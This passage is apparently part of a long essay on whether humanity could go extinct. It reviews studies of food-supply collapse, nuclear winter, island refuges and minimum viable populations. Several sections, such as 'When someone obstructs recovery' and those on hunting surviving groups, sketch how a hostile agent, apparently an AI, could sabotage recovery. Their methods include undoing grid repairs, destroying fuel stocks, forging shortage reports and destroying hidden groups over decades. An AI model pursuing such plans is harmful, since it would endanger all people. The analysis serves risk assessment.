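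The study also assumes that enough transport survives to carry inputs to farms and food to people. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) examines that assumption for the United States. Its model links the power grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce, so that trouble in one slows the others. In this model, a cyberattack on the grid would seriously disrupt the food supply, but fair distribution might still prevent famine. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could cause widespread famine if the grid took a year to recover.

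Blouin and colleagues checked the model against the 2019 blackouts in Venezuela. The worst one lasted about a week over most of the country, so the comparison is a better test of the model's results for the cyberattack than for a year without power. The two models are also not fully independent, because Morgan Rivers and David Denkenberger worked on both. Rivers and Denkenberger belong to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after catastrophes.

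International trade would spread some of the damage to countries that import food. Modelling of the food trade suggests that if crop yields fell by similar amounts worldwide, most countries would lose between a quarter and a half of their food imports. They would lose more than half after a nuclear war that reduced sunlight, because the main exporters would be among the countries worst affected.

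### Farming with fewer inputs

Even the most pessimistic of these estimates, a 60 percent loss, leaves 40 percent of the harvest. The world has around 600 million farms, and more than four-fifths are smaller than two hectares. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa apply about 20 kg of fertiliser nutrients per hectare, compared with a world average of well over 100 kg. Many save their own seed, work with hoes or animals, and eat much of what they grow. If the world's fertiliser factories closed, some of these families would be affected only by changes in market prices.

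Small farms can also depend on outside supplies, though. Smallholders in China and India use large amounts of urea, and many poor farming households buy food for part of the year because their own harvest runs out. Hungry people from cities would also reach these farms. If a tenth of a city of ten million walked into the surrounding farmland, that would be a million people, and some of them would eat the seed grain and oxen that farmers need for the next harvest. Hunger in one year can therefore reduce the food supply in the next.

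Cuba and North Korea lost much of their industrial farming supply in the 1990s, when cheap fuel and fertiliser from the Soviet bloc stopped arriving. In Cuba, average food intake fell by about a third within a few years. People lost weight, and around 50,000 developed nerve damage linked to poor diet, but there was no mass starvation. North Korea also had floods, and its government handled the shortage far worse. Famine there killed several hundred thousand people, perhaps as many as a million, out of about 22 million. Over nine-tenths of the population survived, but both countries could still import some food, and North Korea received a lot of aid. Even so, the contrast between them suggests that how a society shares its food can matter as much as how much it loses.

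### Substitute foods

Denkenberger, Juan García Martínez and their colleagues at ALLFED look for ways to make up the missing food. They propose growing certain bacteria in factories on natural gas or hydrogen and drying them into a protein-rich powder. They also propose using paper mills and similar factories to break wood down into sugar, farming seaweed, which grows quickly on ropes in the sea, and growing food in simple greenhouses. With little more than a press and a fire, people can also crush green leaves and heat the juice until an edible protein separates out.

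*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines how the United States could feed itself if nobody could grow crops, gather wild plants or catch fish, and there were no foreign trade. The scenario assumes that infrastructure is otherwise undamaged, so power stations, chemical plants and roads are available for making food in other ways.

Moersdorf and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which industry fails and the fields remain. They point out that most substitute foods depend on industry in some way, so after a worldwide loss of power people would have to rely mainly on older farming methods. Fields and factories can therefore partly replace each other. Food production would come close to zero only if people lost both, and no single accident is likely to cause that everywhere.

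Cooperation is harder to achieve. The hopeful result for the American cyberattack depends on fair distribution. Worldwide, countries with a surplus would have to keep exporting while their own citizens worried about hunger, and companies would have to share designs and equipment with competitors. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that one country might instead ban food exports, and others might copy it for fear of being left without imports. People could then starve even though the world still had enough food.

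The fertiliser crisis in the Gulf is a discouraging example of officials having a plan to move supplies but not the permission to carry it out. The UN set up a taskforce in March 2026 to get fertiliser through the strait, and its plan needs only 7 to 10 days to start, according to Wongcha-um and Ghoshal. In mid-November the UN was still asking the United States and Iran to allow the shipments.

### When someone obstructs recovery

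All these studies assume the disaster ends. Engineers can then repair the grid, and each repair makes the next one easier. A capable agent could undo the repairs. It would not have to act often to keep a grid from recovering, because manufacturers build large power transformers to order and need one to two years for each, even in normal times.

An agent could also disrupt the period of adjustment. Moersdorf and colleagues regard the first year, when farmers still have diesel, as the time to build wagons and tools, teach old farming methods and set up communications that work without mains power. If an agent destroyed the fuel stocks at the start, farmers would face the later, worse conditions immediately. Forged orders or false reports of shortages could set off hoarding and export bans while food was still plentiful.

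Such interference would disrupt factory-made foods most. A plant that grows bacteria on natural gas cannot be moved and needs gas, power, sterile tanks and spare parts every week. Its owners could guard it against looters, but probably not against an opponent that had already beaten national armies. The studies of these foods show what people could do after a disaster if nobody was trying to stop them, so they give much less reason to expect that people could survive a hostile agent.

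Small farms are harder to disable from a distance because they depend on little that can be cut off. A family that grows cassava with a hoe, for example, needs no fuel deliveries. As with foragers, an agent would have to drive these farmers off their land or ruin it, and either would take far more physical power than disabling a grid.

### How many people the remaining food could feed

The loss needed to starve everyone can be roughly calculated from a harvest of 3 billion tonnes of cereals and a ration of 210 kg per person per year.

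| Fall in the world cereal harvest | Grain left, million tonnes a year | People it could feed |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 1,560 | 7.4 billion |
| 60% | 1,200 | 5.7 billion |
| 90% | 300 | 1.4 billion |
| 99% | 30 | 140 million |
| 99.99% | 0.3 | 1.4 million |

The figures in the last column are upper limits for grain alone, and leave out potatoes, cassava, fruit, fish and everything else people eat. They hold only if people feed no grain to animals, lose none to rats or mould, keep none for seed and share the rest equally. Real distribution would be far worse, and the number of survivors could be a small fraction of these figures.

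If half the harvest were lost, the remaining grain would still be almost enough for everyone, so most deaths would come from failures of transport, water supply, sanitation and public order. About 3.7 billion people live in cities. If deliveries and pumps stopped worldwide for a year, billions could die.

Starvation also slows as people die, because each death leaves more food for the rest, as long as they can reach it and enough of them are fit to farm. Current cereal stocks would last 8.3 billion people about half a year. They could in principle feed 83 million people for 55 years, though most of the grain would spoil before then. If only 830,000 people were alive, they would need about 174,000 tonnes a year, which is roughly what three ordinary grain ships carry.

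Supply failure alone could therefore cause collapse and the largest mass death in history, but very probably not extinction. At least hundreds of millions of people already grow, catch or gather their food near where they live, and they would have the best chance of surviving. An agent that had cut every long supply chain would still have to kill them another way or make the places where they live unable to feed anyone.

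## Who would survive a global catastrophe

A catastrophe can kill almost everyone without bringing humans close to extinction. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a death rate of 99 percent would leave 83 million, roughly the population of Germany. A rate of 99.99 percent would leave about 830,000. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, the threshold for extinction in the forecasting tournament, a catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99994 percent of people.

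A disease that killed 90% of the world's 8.3 billion people would be by far the worst disaster in history, but it would leave 830 million survivors. Each extra nine in the death rate divides the survivors by ten, so a 99% death rate would leave 83 million. The population would have to be divided by ten nearly ten times to reach one person.

### Why the last survivors are the hardest to kill

A hazard usually kills a smaller share of people the second time it strikes, because those who survived the first time tend to be isolated, immune or prepared. Suppose that 99 percent of people live where a disaster kills 999 in every 1,000, and 1 percent live in sheltered places where it kills one in ten. About 83 million people survive, nine-tenths of them in the sheltered places. An identical second disaster kills only 19 percent of those survivors and leaves 67 million. If everyone had faced the same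 99 percent risk of death both times, only 830,000 would be left.

Some people also survive a disaster by luck, which does not help them in the next one. Someone who happened to be down a mine the first time has no better chance the second time, whereas an islander keeps the advantage of living on an island.

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Hanson (2007) shows how much depends on these differences between people. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that the severity exceeds *s* follows a power law, *ks*^(−α), where *k* is a constant. When α is small, huge events are not much rarer than large ones. For deaths in wars, α is about 0.41, so a war ten times as deadly is only about 2.6 times as rare. If that pattern holds for the largest wars, those few wars account for most of the expected deaths.

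No data cover events that kill most of humanity, so Hanson extends the curve in two ways. In the "hard cutoff" version, people are about equally resistant, and any event severe enough to kill the whole population does so. With parameters roughly like those for wars, the chance of such an event is about one in a thousand per year. In the "soft cutoff" version, resistance varies widely. If *S* is the severity of the event, *T* the total population and *D* the number who die, then 1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*.

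Rearranging the formula gives *T*²/(*S* + *T*) survivors. An event with a severity equal to the whole population kills half of it. The severity must be about 10,000 times the population to kill 99.99 percent of people, and about 83 million times the population to leave only 100 survivors out of 8.3 billion. Hanson assumes that humanity needs 100 survivors living near one another, and puts the yearly chance of ending up with fewer at one in 500,000. The assumption about how much people differ changes the risk about 500-fold.

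Hanson calls the analysis crude, and its weakest part is the extension of the power law. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, points out that earthquakes have a physical limit, because rock breaks before it can store enough energy for one much above magnitude 9.6. The 1960 earthquake in Chile was about that size and was nowhere near a global catastrophe. Wars have no such fixed limit, but we can learn little from past wars about one that would kill billions. The comparison between the two cutoffs is more useful, because it shows that a hazard that reaches everyone equally is much more dangerous than one that some people can escape.

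### Famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear war is the best-studied example of a catastrophe that could kill billions. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. Sunlight would heat the soot and make it rise further, and it could stay up for years, darkening and cooling the ground. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues (2022) that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States.

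The modellers ran a climate model for several amounts of soot and used its output to drive models of crops and fisheries. They worked out how many people each country could feed in the second year, after people had eaten the stored food. For the figures below, they assumed that all international food trade stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each country gives as many people as it can 1,911 kcal a day and the rest nothing.

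| Soot, million tonnes | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the worst case, the average temperature over cropland falls by as much as 14.8 °C. The global average temperature in the last ice age was about 5 °C lower than now. The United States, Russia and China each lose about 99 percent of their food calories in the second year, while India loses 65 percent. Even so, there is enough food for almost 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the study, which used 2010 population figures.

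The estimate leaves out things that would make the famine worse, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser, killing frosts and the loss of pollinating insects. It also leaves out most of what people would do in response, such as planting hardier crops or making food in factories. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* concludes that the United States could start making enough food without farming before its stocks ran out, but only if its industry were intact, which is unlikely after a large nuclear war.

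Scientists disagree most about the soot. A team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, predicted in 2019 that a war would produce less soot and spread it less widely, and so have milder effects. The effects depend on how much of a modern city burns, how high the smoke rises and how much of it rain removes on the way up. Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 confirmed that sunlight can lift smoke into the stratosphere and keep it there for months. But those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest case in the table.

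The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review that the US Congress requested. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how any particular war would affect the climate. It found the effects of fires and smoke especially uncertain, along with the effects on ecosystems and society. Its largest scenario for future studies has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the worst case in the table. It also judged that a country would probably use about half of its arsenal. The case with 150 million tonnes of soot is therefore probably too severe for a war fought with today's weapons, although the amount of soot also depends on the targets.

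Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their judgement, but accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

Billions of lives depend on who is right, but the answer matters much less for extinction, because even in the most severe of these famine models, more than a billion people have food. Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion in Scientific American. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

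Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied nuclear winter since the 1980s, allows for a worse outcome. The notice for his October 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), gives estimates ranging from no deaths to the death of everyone on Earth. It suggests that climate effects and social breakdown could together kill nearly the whole population. Social breakdown could kill many people who would otherwise have enough food, but the famine models do not include it, and nobody has shown how it would kill the last few million.

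Survivors of a nuclear war would also face strong ultraviolet light once the smoke thins, because hot smoke in the stratosphere destroys ozone. In simulations published by Bardeen and colleagues in 2021, the largest war destroys up to 75 percent of the world's ozone. The UV index then exceeds 35 in the tropics for several years (11 already counts as extreme). *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses these and later simulations to estimate extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Skin cancer usually takes years or decades to kill, so people could still have children and raise them. Damage to crops and eyesight would be a more immediate problem for people farming outdoors.

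### Islands that could feed themselves

The soot would spread around the world but affect some places less than others. Islands would stay milder because oceans cool more slowly than land, and slightly less smoke would reach the Southern Hemisphere. In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, Boyd and Wilson looked for island countries that could survive and help others rebuild. They first tested which could still feed their people in a severe nuclear winter, then compared them on other measures of resilience, because a society with enough food can still collapse without energy or working institutions.

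The best candidates for surviving a global catastrophe are Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, according to The Jerusalem Post. These five countries have about 35 million people. If all of them lived and everyone else died, about 99.6 percent of humanity would be dead, and the survivors would include engineers, doctors and farmers with their equipment.

Australia does well in the famine models largely because of wheat. Without trade, wheat would supply almost half of Australians' calories, and the simulated crop shrinks only slightly or grows better in cooler weather. This makes the result sensitive to errors in how one model treats one crop. The country might also have to cope with large numbers of refugees. New Zealand normally exports several times as much food as its people eat, but it imports its petrol and diesel and closed its only oil refinery in 2022.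 Farmers would still have grass and cows, but without imported fuel they might struggle to get milk to the cities.

Boyd and Wilson had already ranked islands as refuges from an extreme pandemic in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*. Their index combines 14 measures and gives Australia 0.71 out of 1, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. An island can close its borders to keep out a disease, and several did so successfully during COVID-19. The same three countries do well against both dangers, which helps if the world faces only one of them at a time, but it also means that the two lists contain fewer separate refuges than they seem to.

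### From collapse to extinction

People who survive the initial catastrophe still have to live without the industry and trade that used to supply them. Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* is the most detailed attempt to estimate whether they could. Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

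Rodriguez considers three scenarios. In the mildest, half of humanity dies but roads, buildings and the climate are unharmed, and Rodriguez thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely. In the next, 90 percent die, infrastructure suffers major damage and the climate cools severely, as in a nuclear winter, but Rodriguez still rates extinction very unlikely. In the worst, 99.99 percent die, leaving 800,000 people in a damaged and temporarily colder world, and Rodriguez calls extinction "fairly unlikely". Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if the climate and infrastructure are undamaged.

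Survivors would at first live on what everyone else had left behind. Rodriguez calls this time the grace period and thinks it would last a year to a decade in the mildest case and probably more than a decade in the worst, when spoilage would be the main limit. People would use the grace period to learn to farm, fish and hunt.

History gives some reason to doubt that survivors would learn the necessary skills fast enough. More than a hundred men on John Franklin's Arctic expedition died in the 1840s in a region where Inuit families knew how to find food, because the sailors lacked skills that the Inuit had built up over generations. Rodriguez replies that one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and that at least a tenth of them could probably carry on after the mildest catastrophe. Carl Shulman, in a comment on the post, considers a tenth far too low. He also argues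 that survivors would do much better than hunter-gatherers, because they would have potatoes, ploughs, crop rotation and plenty of scrap metal.

Survival depends as much on the number of separate groups as on the number of people. If each of *n* groups independently has a chance *q* of dying out, the chance that they all die out is *qⁿ*. Rodriguez applies this formula to 800,000 survivors.

| Groups | Chance that each group dies out | Chance that everyone dies |
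|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 people | 99% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 people | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 people | 90% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 people | 80% | 17% |

A community of 100,000 would be much more likely to survive than one of 1,000, and Rodriguez considers 80 percent the highest believable estimate of its risk of dying out. Larger groups look riskier in this table only because there are fewer of them.

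The result depends heavily on the assumption that each group's fate is independent of the others'. This is a reasonable approximation for many of the troubles survivors would face, since a drought in one valley does nothing to people on another continent. But if there is also a 5 percent chance of something that kills every group at once, the risk that all 800 groups die out rises from 1 in 3,000 to just over 5 percent, and adding another thousand groups barely changes it. Rodriguez acknowledges that linked fates would raise the risk, and gives nuclear winter as a hardship that all the groups would share.

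Rodriguez also worries that frightened groups might avoid one another and stay too small to last. They would probably meet eventually, because survivors would go to the same rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and some would have working radios. These judgements come from fairly quick research. Rodriguez spent about an hour on whether 800,000 people would survive later droughts, storms and epidemics, and calls the whole analysis a first step. It deliberately excludes the possibility of a second catastrophe.

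### Shelters, submarines and polar stations

Some people already live or work in places that could outlast a disaster, and others have built shelters for that purpose. The table gives Beckstead's figures for shelters and submarines, some more than a decade old, along with rough figures for Antarctica.

| Refuge | People | How long supplies last | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss communal shelters | Places for about 8.6 million | 4.5 months | Food, then somewhere to farm |
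| Private shelters from one US firm | 8 to 200 in each | 6 months to 5 years | Food, filters and spare parts |
| US nuclear submarines | More than 100 in each | More than 90 days | Food and dockyard maintenance |
| Antarctic stations in winter | About 1,000 in all | The winter, plus a reserve | Nearly all food and fuel |

Antarctic stations are very isolated but not self-sufficient. The South Pole's winter crew of about 40 people normally see no aircraft from February to late October, so they would be among the last to catch a new disease. However, the stations depend on ships and planes for heating fuel, and nobody can farm outdoors there. If deliveries stopped, crews on the coast could hunt seals and penguins for a while, but the people at the Pole would have to leave or die once their fuel ran out.

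In 2017 Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green proposed converting nuclear submarines into refuges. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* lists this among the most cost-effective options. A submarine's reactor can run for many years without refuelling, and it powers machines that make oxygen and fresh water from seawater. Food would run out first. A hundred people eat about 21 tonnes of grain a year, so a large submarine without its missiles could carry enough for a decade. The crew would still need parts and a dockyard, and eventually land where they could raise children. Many navies have few or no women on submarines, so a refuge would need more women than an ordinary crew includes.

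*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) recommends refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and able to work without any help from the surface. The main difficulties are food and waste. An underground group can grow crops under lamps, but this takes a great deal of electricity, and when the lamps fail the group must live on stored food.

Beckstead doubts that special refuges would often make the difference between survival and extinction. A refuge would matter only if its residents survived a disaster from which people outside could not recover without them. Most disasters either leave many other survivors, including some of the world's most isolated peoples, or do lasting damage that people in a shelter could not wait out. A refuge would be most useful in a famine in which people fight over food, because a hidden group with its own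 supplies could stay out of the fighting.

Beckstead puts "runaway AI" in a separate class with alien invasion, and says such powerful hostile forces would probably have little trouble destroying anyone in a refuge. Beckstead gives no further argument for this. The conclusion is reasonable for an agent that already controls the planet, but a weaker agent would first have to find the refuge and get in. A bunker built to withstand a nuclear blast would be hard to attack, although the people inside would have to leave when their food ran out.

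### What past survival says about an agent

Humans and their relatives have lived through ice ages, eruptions and epidemics. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019, from the long survival of the genus *Homo*, that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites this figure along with risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that it ignores how such hazards might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. The record is strong evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, because both have been hazards throughout that time, but it includes no case of an actor with global reach trying to kill every human.

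Colonisation is a closer comparison to a capable agent, because colonists could plan and return. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by Europeans in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries killed 90 percent of the indigenous people of the Americas. War, enslavement and the loss of land added to the deaths, often where epidemics had already weakened the survivors. Millions of their descendants are alive today, but some peoples disappeared entirely. Most colonists wanted land, labour or converts and had no plan to kill everyone, so these survivors are only limited reassurance about an agent that had such a plan.

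An agent could also cause several disasters together. Beckstead considers only one catastrophe at a time, because a combination is very improbable if the disasters are independent. If three kinds of disaster each had a 1 percent chance in a given century, the chance of all three would be one in a million. But an agent able to cause all three could choose when they happened, for example by cutting off shipping during a famine, when an island most needed fuel and spare parts. Even without an agent, one disaster can lead to others. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that a limited nuclear war could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from the fighting.

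Separation would also protect survivors less against an agent that is looking for them. In Rodriguez's calculation, bad luck for a group in the Andes doesn't affect a group in Siberia. But if the same agent is looking for both, anything it learns from finding one may help it find the other. In a related comment about human wars, Shulman places most of the extinction risk from weapons of mass destruction in a possible future with far larger arsenals, including billions of robotic drones that hunt survivors, even in bunkers.

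Vermeer also thinks that an AI would have to act again after society collapsed to kill everyone. It might have plenty of time. If 800 groups survived and an agent destroyed 10 percent of the remaining groups each year, only one would be left, on average, after about 63 years. If the survivors also multiplied by 4 percent a year, as the Hutterites did, and formed new groups at the same rate, reaching that point would take about a century. But if the agent could destroy only 3 percent of the groups each year, their number would grow. Groups that were good at hiding would make up more and more of the survivors, so the agent would have to keep improving its search to continue destroying groups at the same rate.

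## How few people could restart the population

A group can live through a catastrophe and still die out generations later because it is too small, so an attacker might only have to reduce the survivors below some critical number and wait. Conservation biologists have tried to calculate such numbers since around 1980, mainly to decide how many members a threatened species needs to persist.

### Minimum viable population

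In 1981 the ecologist Mark Shaffer defined the minimum viable population as the smallest isolated population with a 99 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years despite foreseeable bad luck, genetic problems and natural catastrophes. According to *Minimum viable populations* (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011), Shaffer chose the 99 percent and the 1,000 years "tentatively and arbitrarily", and later researchers more often used a 95 percent chance over 50 to 100 years. A figure for the minimum therefore means little without the probability and period it is based on.

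Chance is one threat to a small group, because random variation in births and deaths averages out only in a large population. In the simplest model, everyone has the same yearly chance *b* of having a child and *d* of dying. If *b* is larger than *d*, a group of *n* people eventually dies out with probability (*d*/*b*)ⁿ. With three births and two deaths a year per hundred people, the risk is 1.7 percent for a group of ten and negligible for a group of 50. With only 2.1 births to two deaths, a group of 50 has a 9 percent risk. The model ignores age and sex, which matter in tiny groups. If a group has only ten children, for example, the chance that all are the same sex is one in 512.

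Adding people does less to protect a group from local disasters. A storm, an epidemic or a failed harvest can strike everyone in one valley, whether 100 or 500 people live there.

The third threat is inbreeding. Most people carry a few gene variants that cause harm only if a child inherits the same one from both parents. Related parents are more likely to share such variants, and in a small isolated group everyone eventually becomes related. Even one or two newcomers in each generation would slow this a great deal.

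### How fast variation disappears

How fast a population loses genetic variation depends on its effective population size, *Nₑ*. This is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and equal numbers of men and women, that would lose variation as fast as the real one. *Nₑ* is usually smaller than the actual number of people. Ten men and 90 women, for example, have an effective size of only 36, because half of every child's genes come from one of the ten men.

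An idealised population of *N* people carries 2*N* copies of each gene. Two copies picked at random in the next generation therefore have a 1/(2*N*) chance of coming from the same parental copy, and the population loses that fraction of its variation. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, give the formula for *t* generations:

*Hₜ*/*H₀* = (1 − 1/(2*Nₑ*))ᵗ

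Here *H* is heterozygosity, the chance that a person's two copies of a gene differ. For humans, 40 generations is about 1,000 years.

| Effective size | Lost per generation | Lost after 5 generations | Lost after 40 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 23% | 87% |
| 50 | 1% | 4.9% | 33% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% |

The table assumes that the population stays the same size. If a group with an effective size of 50 doubles every generation, it loses 1 percent of its genetic diversity, then 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and the total loss never gets much above 2 percent. A brief bottleneck, even a severe one, therefore does much less genetic damage than staying at a few dozen people for centuries.

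### From 50/500 to 100/1,000

In 1980 the geneticists Ian Franklin and Michael Soulé proposed what became the 50/500 rule. An effective population size of 50 would prevent serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 would indefinitely preserve a population's ability to evolve. They based the lower number on animal breeders' experience and limited data on domestic and laboratory animals. At the higher number, new mutations should replace genetic variation as fast as chance removes it.

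Frankham and colleagues think both numbers should at least double, from 50 to 100 and from 500 to 1,000. Housefly populations kept at an effective size of about 90 for five generations still suffered from inbreeding. In the wild, five generations at an effective size of 50 would lower fitness (survival and reproduction combined) by an average of 26 percent. But Frankham and colleagues also say that populations below 1,000 "are not doomed to extinction in the short to medium term".

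A population needs more adults than the effective size a rule sets, because in wild species the effective size averages only a tenth to a fifth of the adults counted. The old 50/500 rule therefore means roughly 250 to 500 adults in the short term and 2,500 to 5,000 in the long term, according to ConservationBytes' *We’re sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* (2014). The revised rule means 500 to 1,000 adults in the short term and 5,000 to 10,000 in the long term.

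The 26 percent figure is probably too high for people. After five generations at an effective size of 50, people would be slightly less inbred than the children of first cousins. The death rate before adulthood is about 3.5 percentage points higher for the children of first cousins than for other children, which would make the loss after five generations about 3 percent. That estimate leaves out effects on fertility, and survivors without medicine would do worse. But even a 26 percent loss would not stop an otherwise thriving group from growing. At the Hutterites' growth rate, a population multiplies by about 2.7 in 25 years, and with 26 percent fewer surviving children it would still nearly double.

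### Why one number does not fit every species

*Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) collected 287 published estimates of the minimum viable population, covering 212 species. The original studies used different survival probabilities and time periods, so the team adjusted all the estimates to a 99 percent chance of lasting 40 generations, with inbreeding and catastrophes included. The median was 4,169 individuals overall and 3,876 for mammals.

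Some conservationists began to treat 5,000 adults as a target for any species. Flather and colleagues objected that estimates vary enormously even within one species. After the same adjustment, estimates for grizzly bears range from 395 to 44,259, and those for mountain gorillas from 630 to 11,919. The factors used in the adjustment explained only 6.3 percent of the variation between estimates. Estimates also depend on which populations are included. In another dataset, of 1,198 populations, the median fell from 1,181 to 355 when they kept only populations that were neither growing nor shrinking much.

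In its reply, *Minimum viable population size: not magic, but necessary* (2011), Traill's team accepted that the minimum differs substantially between species but thought it imprudent to ignore the concept. Flather and colleagues also suspect that long-term survival takes several populations totalling thousands of individuals, so the two sides are closer than the argument suggests.

Some animals have lasted a long time with fewer. Chan, Anderson and Hadly (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck*, used ancient DNA to study a burrowing rodent in Patagonia. They estimate that its effective number of females fell by 99.7 percent, to under 300, and it survived for at least 2,000 years afterwards with little genetic diversity.

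### Human groups that started small

In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn, an uninhabited island in the South Pacific, with about 18 Polynesians. Ten years later, murder, accidents and illness had left only one adult man, along with about ten women and some 20 children. By 1856 the population had grown to more than 190, a rate of about 3 percent a year, with the help of a few newcomers. All the islanders moved to Norfolk Island that year because they feared Pitcairn could not support them.

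On Pingelap, a coral atoll in Micronesia, inbreeding made many people's lives harder without threatening the island's survival. A typhoon in about 1775 and the famine after it left around 20 survivors out of nearly a thousand people. The population recovered, but today between 4 and 10 percent of Pingelapese see no colours and find bright light painful, a condition that affects about one person in 30,000 elsewhere. Islanders trace it to a single survivor. People have the condition when they inherit two faulty copies of a gene. One faulty copy among the survivors' 40 would have been 2.5 percent of the total. If people marry at random, about 20 percent of all copies must be faulty for 4 percent of people to inherit two, so the variant became about eight times as common in a few generations.

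The geneticist Jody Hey estimated in 2005 that the first people to settle the Americas had an effective population size of about 80, and a later estimate put it at about 250. The actual group would have been several times larger. Its descendants numbered in the tens of millions by the time Columbus arrived.

These cases suggest that Hanson's assumption of 100 survivors is optimistic but not absurd. But they are a biased sample, because groups that die out leave few records. Polynesians lived on Pitcairn centuries before the mutineers arrived, but had died out or left by then. The Norse colony in Greenland had perhaps 2,000 people and lasted more than 400 years before it disappeared in the fifteenth century.

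### A possible bottleneck 900,000 years ago

Human ancestors may have survived as a small population for much longer. Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that human ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for 117,000 years. At that size, the formula gives a loss of about 85 percent of the original variation over that period, not counting new mutations.

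The FitCoal method counts how many genetic variants appear in one of the sampled genomes, how many in two, and so on. It then looks for the population history that best reproduces those counts. But very different histories can produce nearly the same counts.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, tested this by inventing a history in which the population declined only mildly but the counts came out almost identical. Two other methods recovered roughly the right history from simulated genomes, but FitCoal reported a sharp bottleneck that wasn't in it. Deng and colleagues also found it odd that Hu's team saw the bottleneck in African populations but not in others. These populations separated less than 100,000 years ago, so they should all show traces of any event 900,000 years ago. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence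 for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model without the bottleneck fits the data better.

Hu's team defends its result in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They report that FitCoal reliably finds the bottleneck in simulated data that contain one, while mushi, a program both critical papers used, misses it. They add that fossils and past climate fit the timing. But a method that finds real bottlenecks can also report false ones, which was Deng and colleagues' objection.

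The ancestral population may also have been more complicated than in any of these models. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) presents evidence of two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. The larger one went through a strong bottleneck just after the split, far earlier than Hu's date.

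The 1,280 figure is therefore too doubtful to prove that so few people can last 100,000 years. Even if it is right, those ancestors grew up finding their own food, unlike most people who would survive a modern collapse.

### What survivors need besides genes

Rodriguez thought extinction would become more likely than not once the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, well above most of the genetic minimums. The gap exists because the genetic minimums leave out other factors, such as whether the survivors can find each other and feed themselves.

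The settlers on Pitcairn had iron tools, livestock and seeds from the ship. The Polynesian women knew how to make bark cloth and cook the local crops, and breadfruit planted by earlier inhabitants was already growing there. A submarine crew put ashore there without those supplies and skills might have starved.

Rare skills are the first to disappear in a small group. The world has roughly one doctor for every 600 people, so 100 survivors chosen at random would have about a 15 percent chance of including one, while 2,000 would have a 96 percent chance. Farming skills are much more common. The survivors must also include enough women of childbearing age.

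Survivors need land that can support them through the first winter and as their numbers grow. An island with food for only 200 people might keep the effective population size near 50 for centuries, and the group would then lose a third of its genetic variation in 1,000 years. Survivors who can spread to new land avoid this loss and protect themselves against local disasters.

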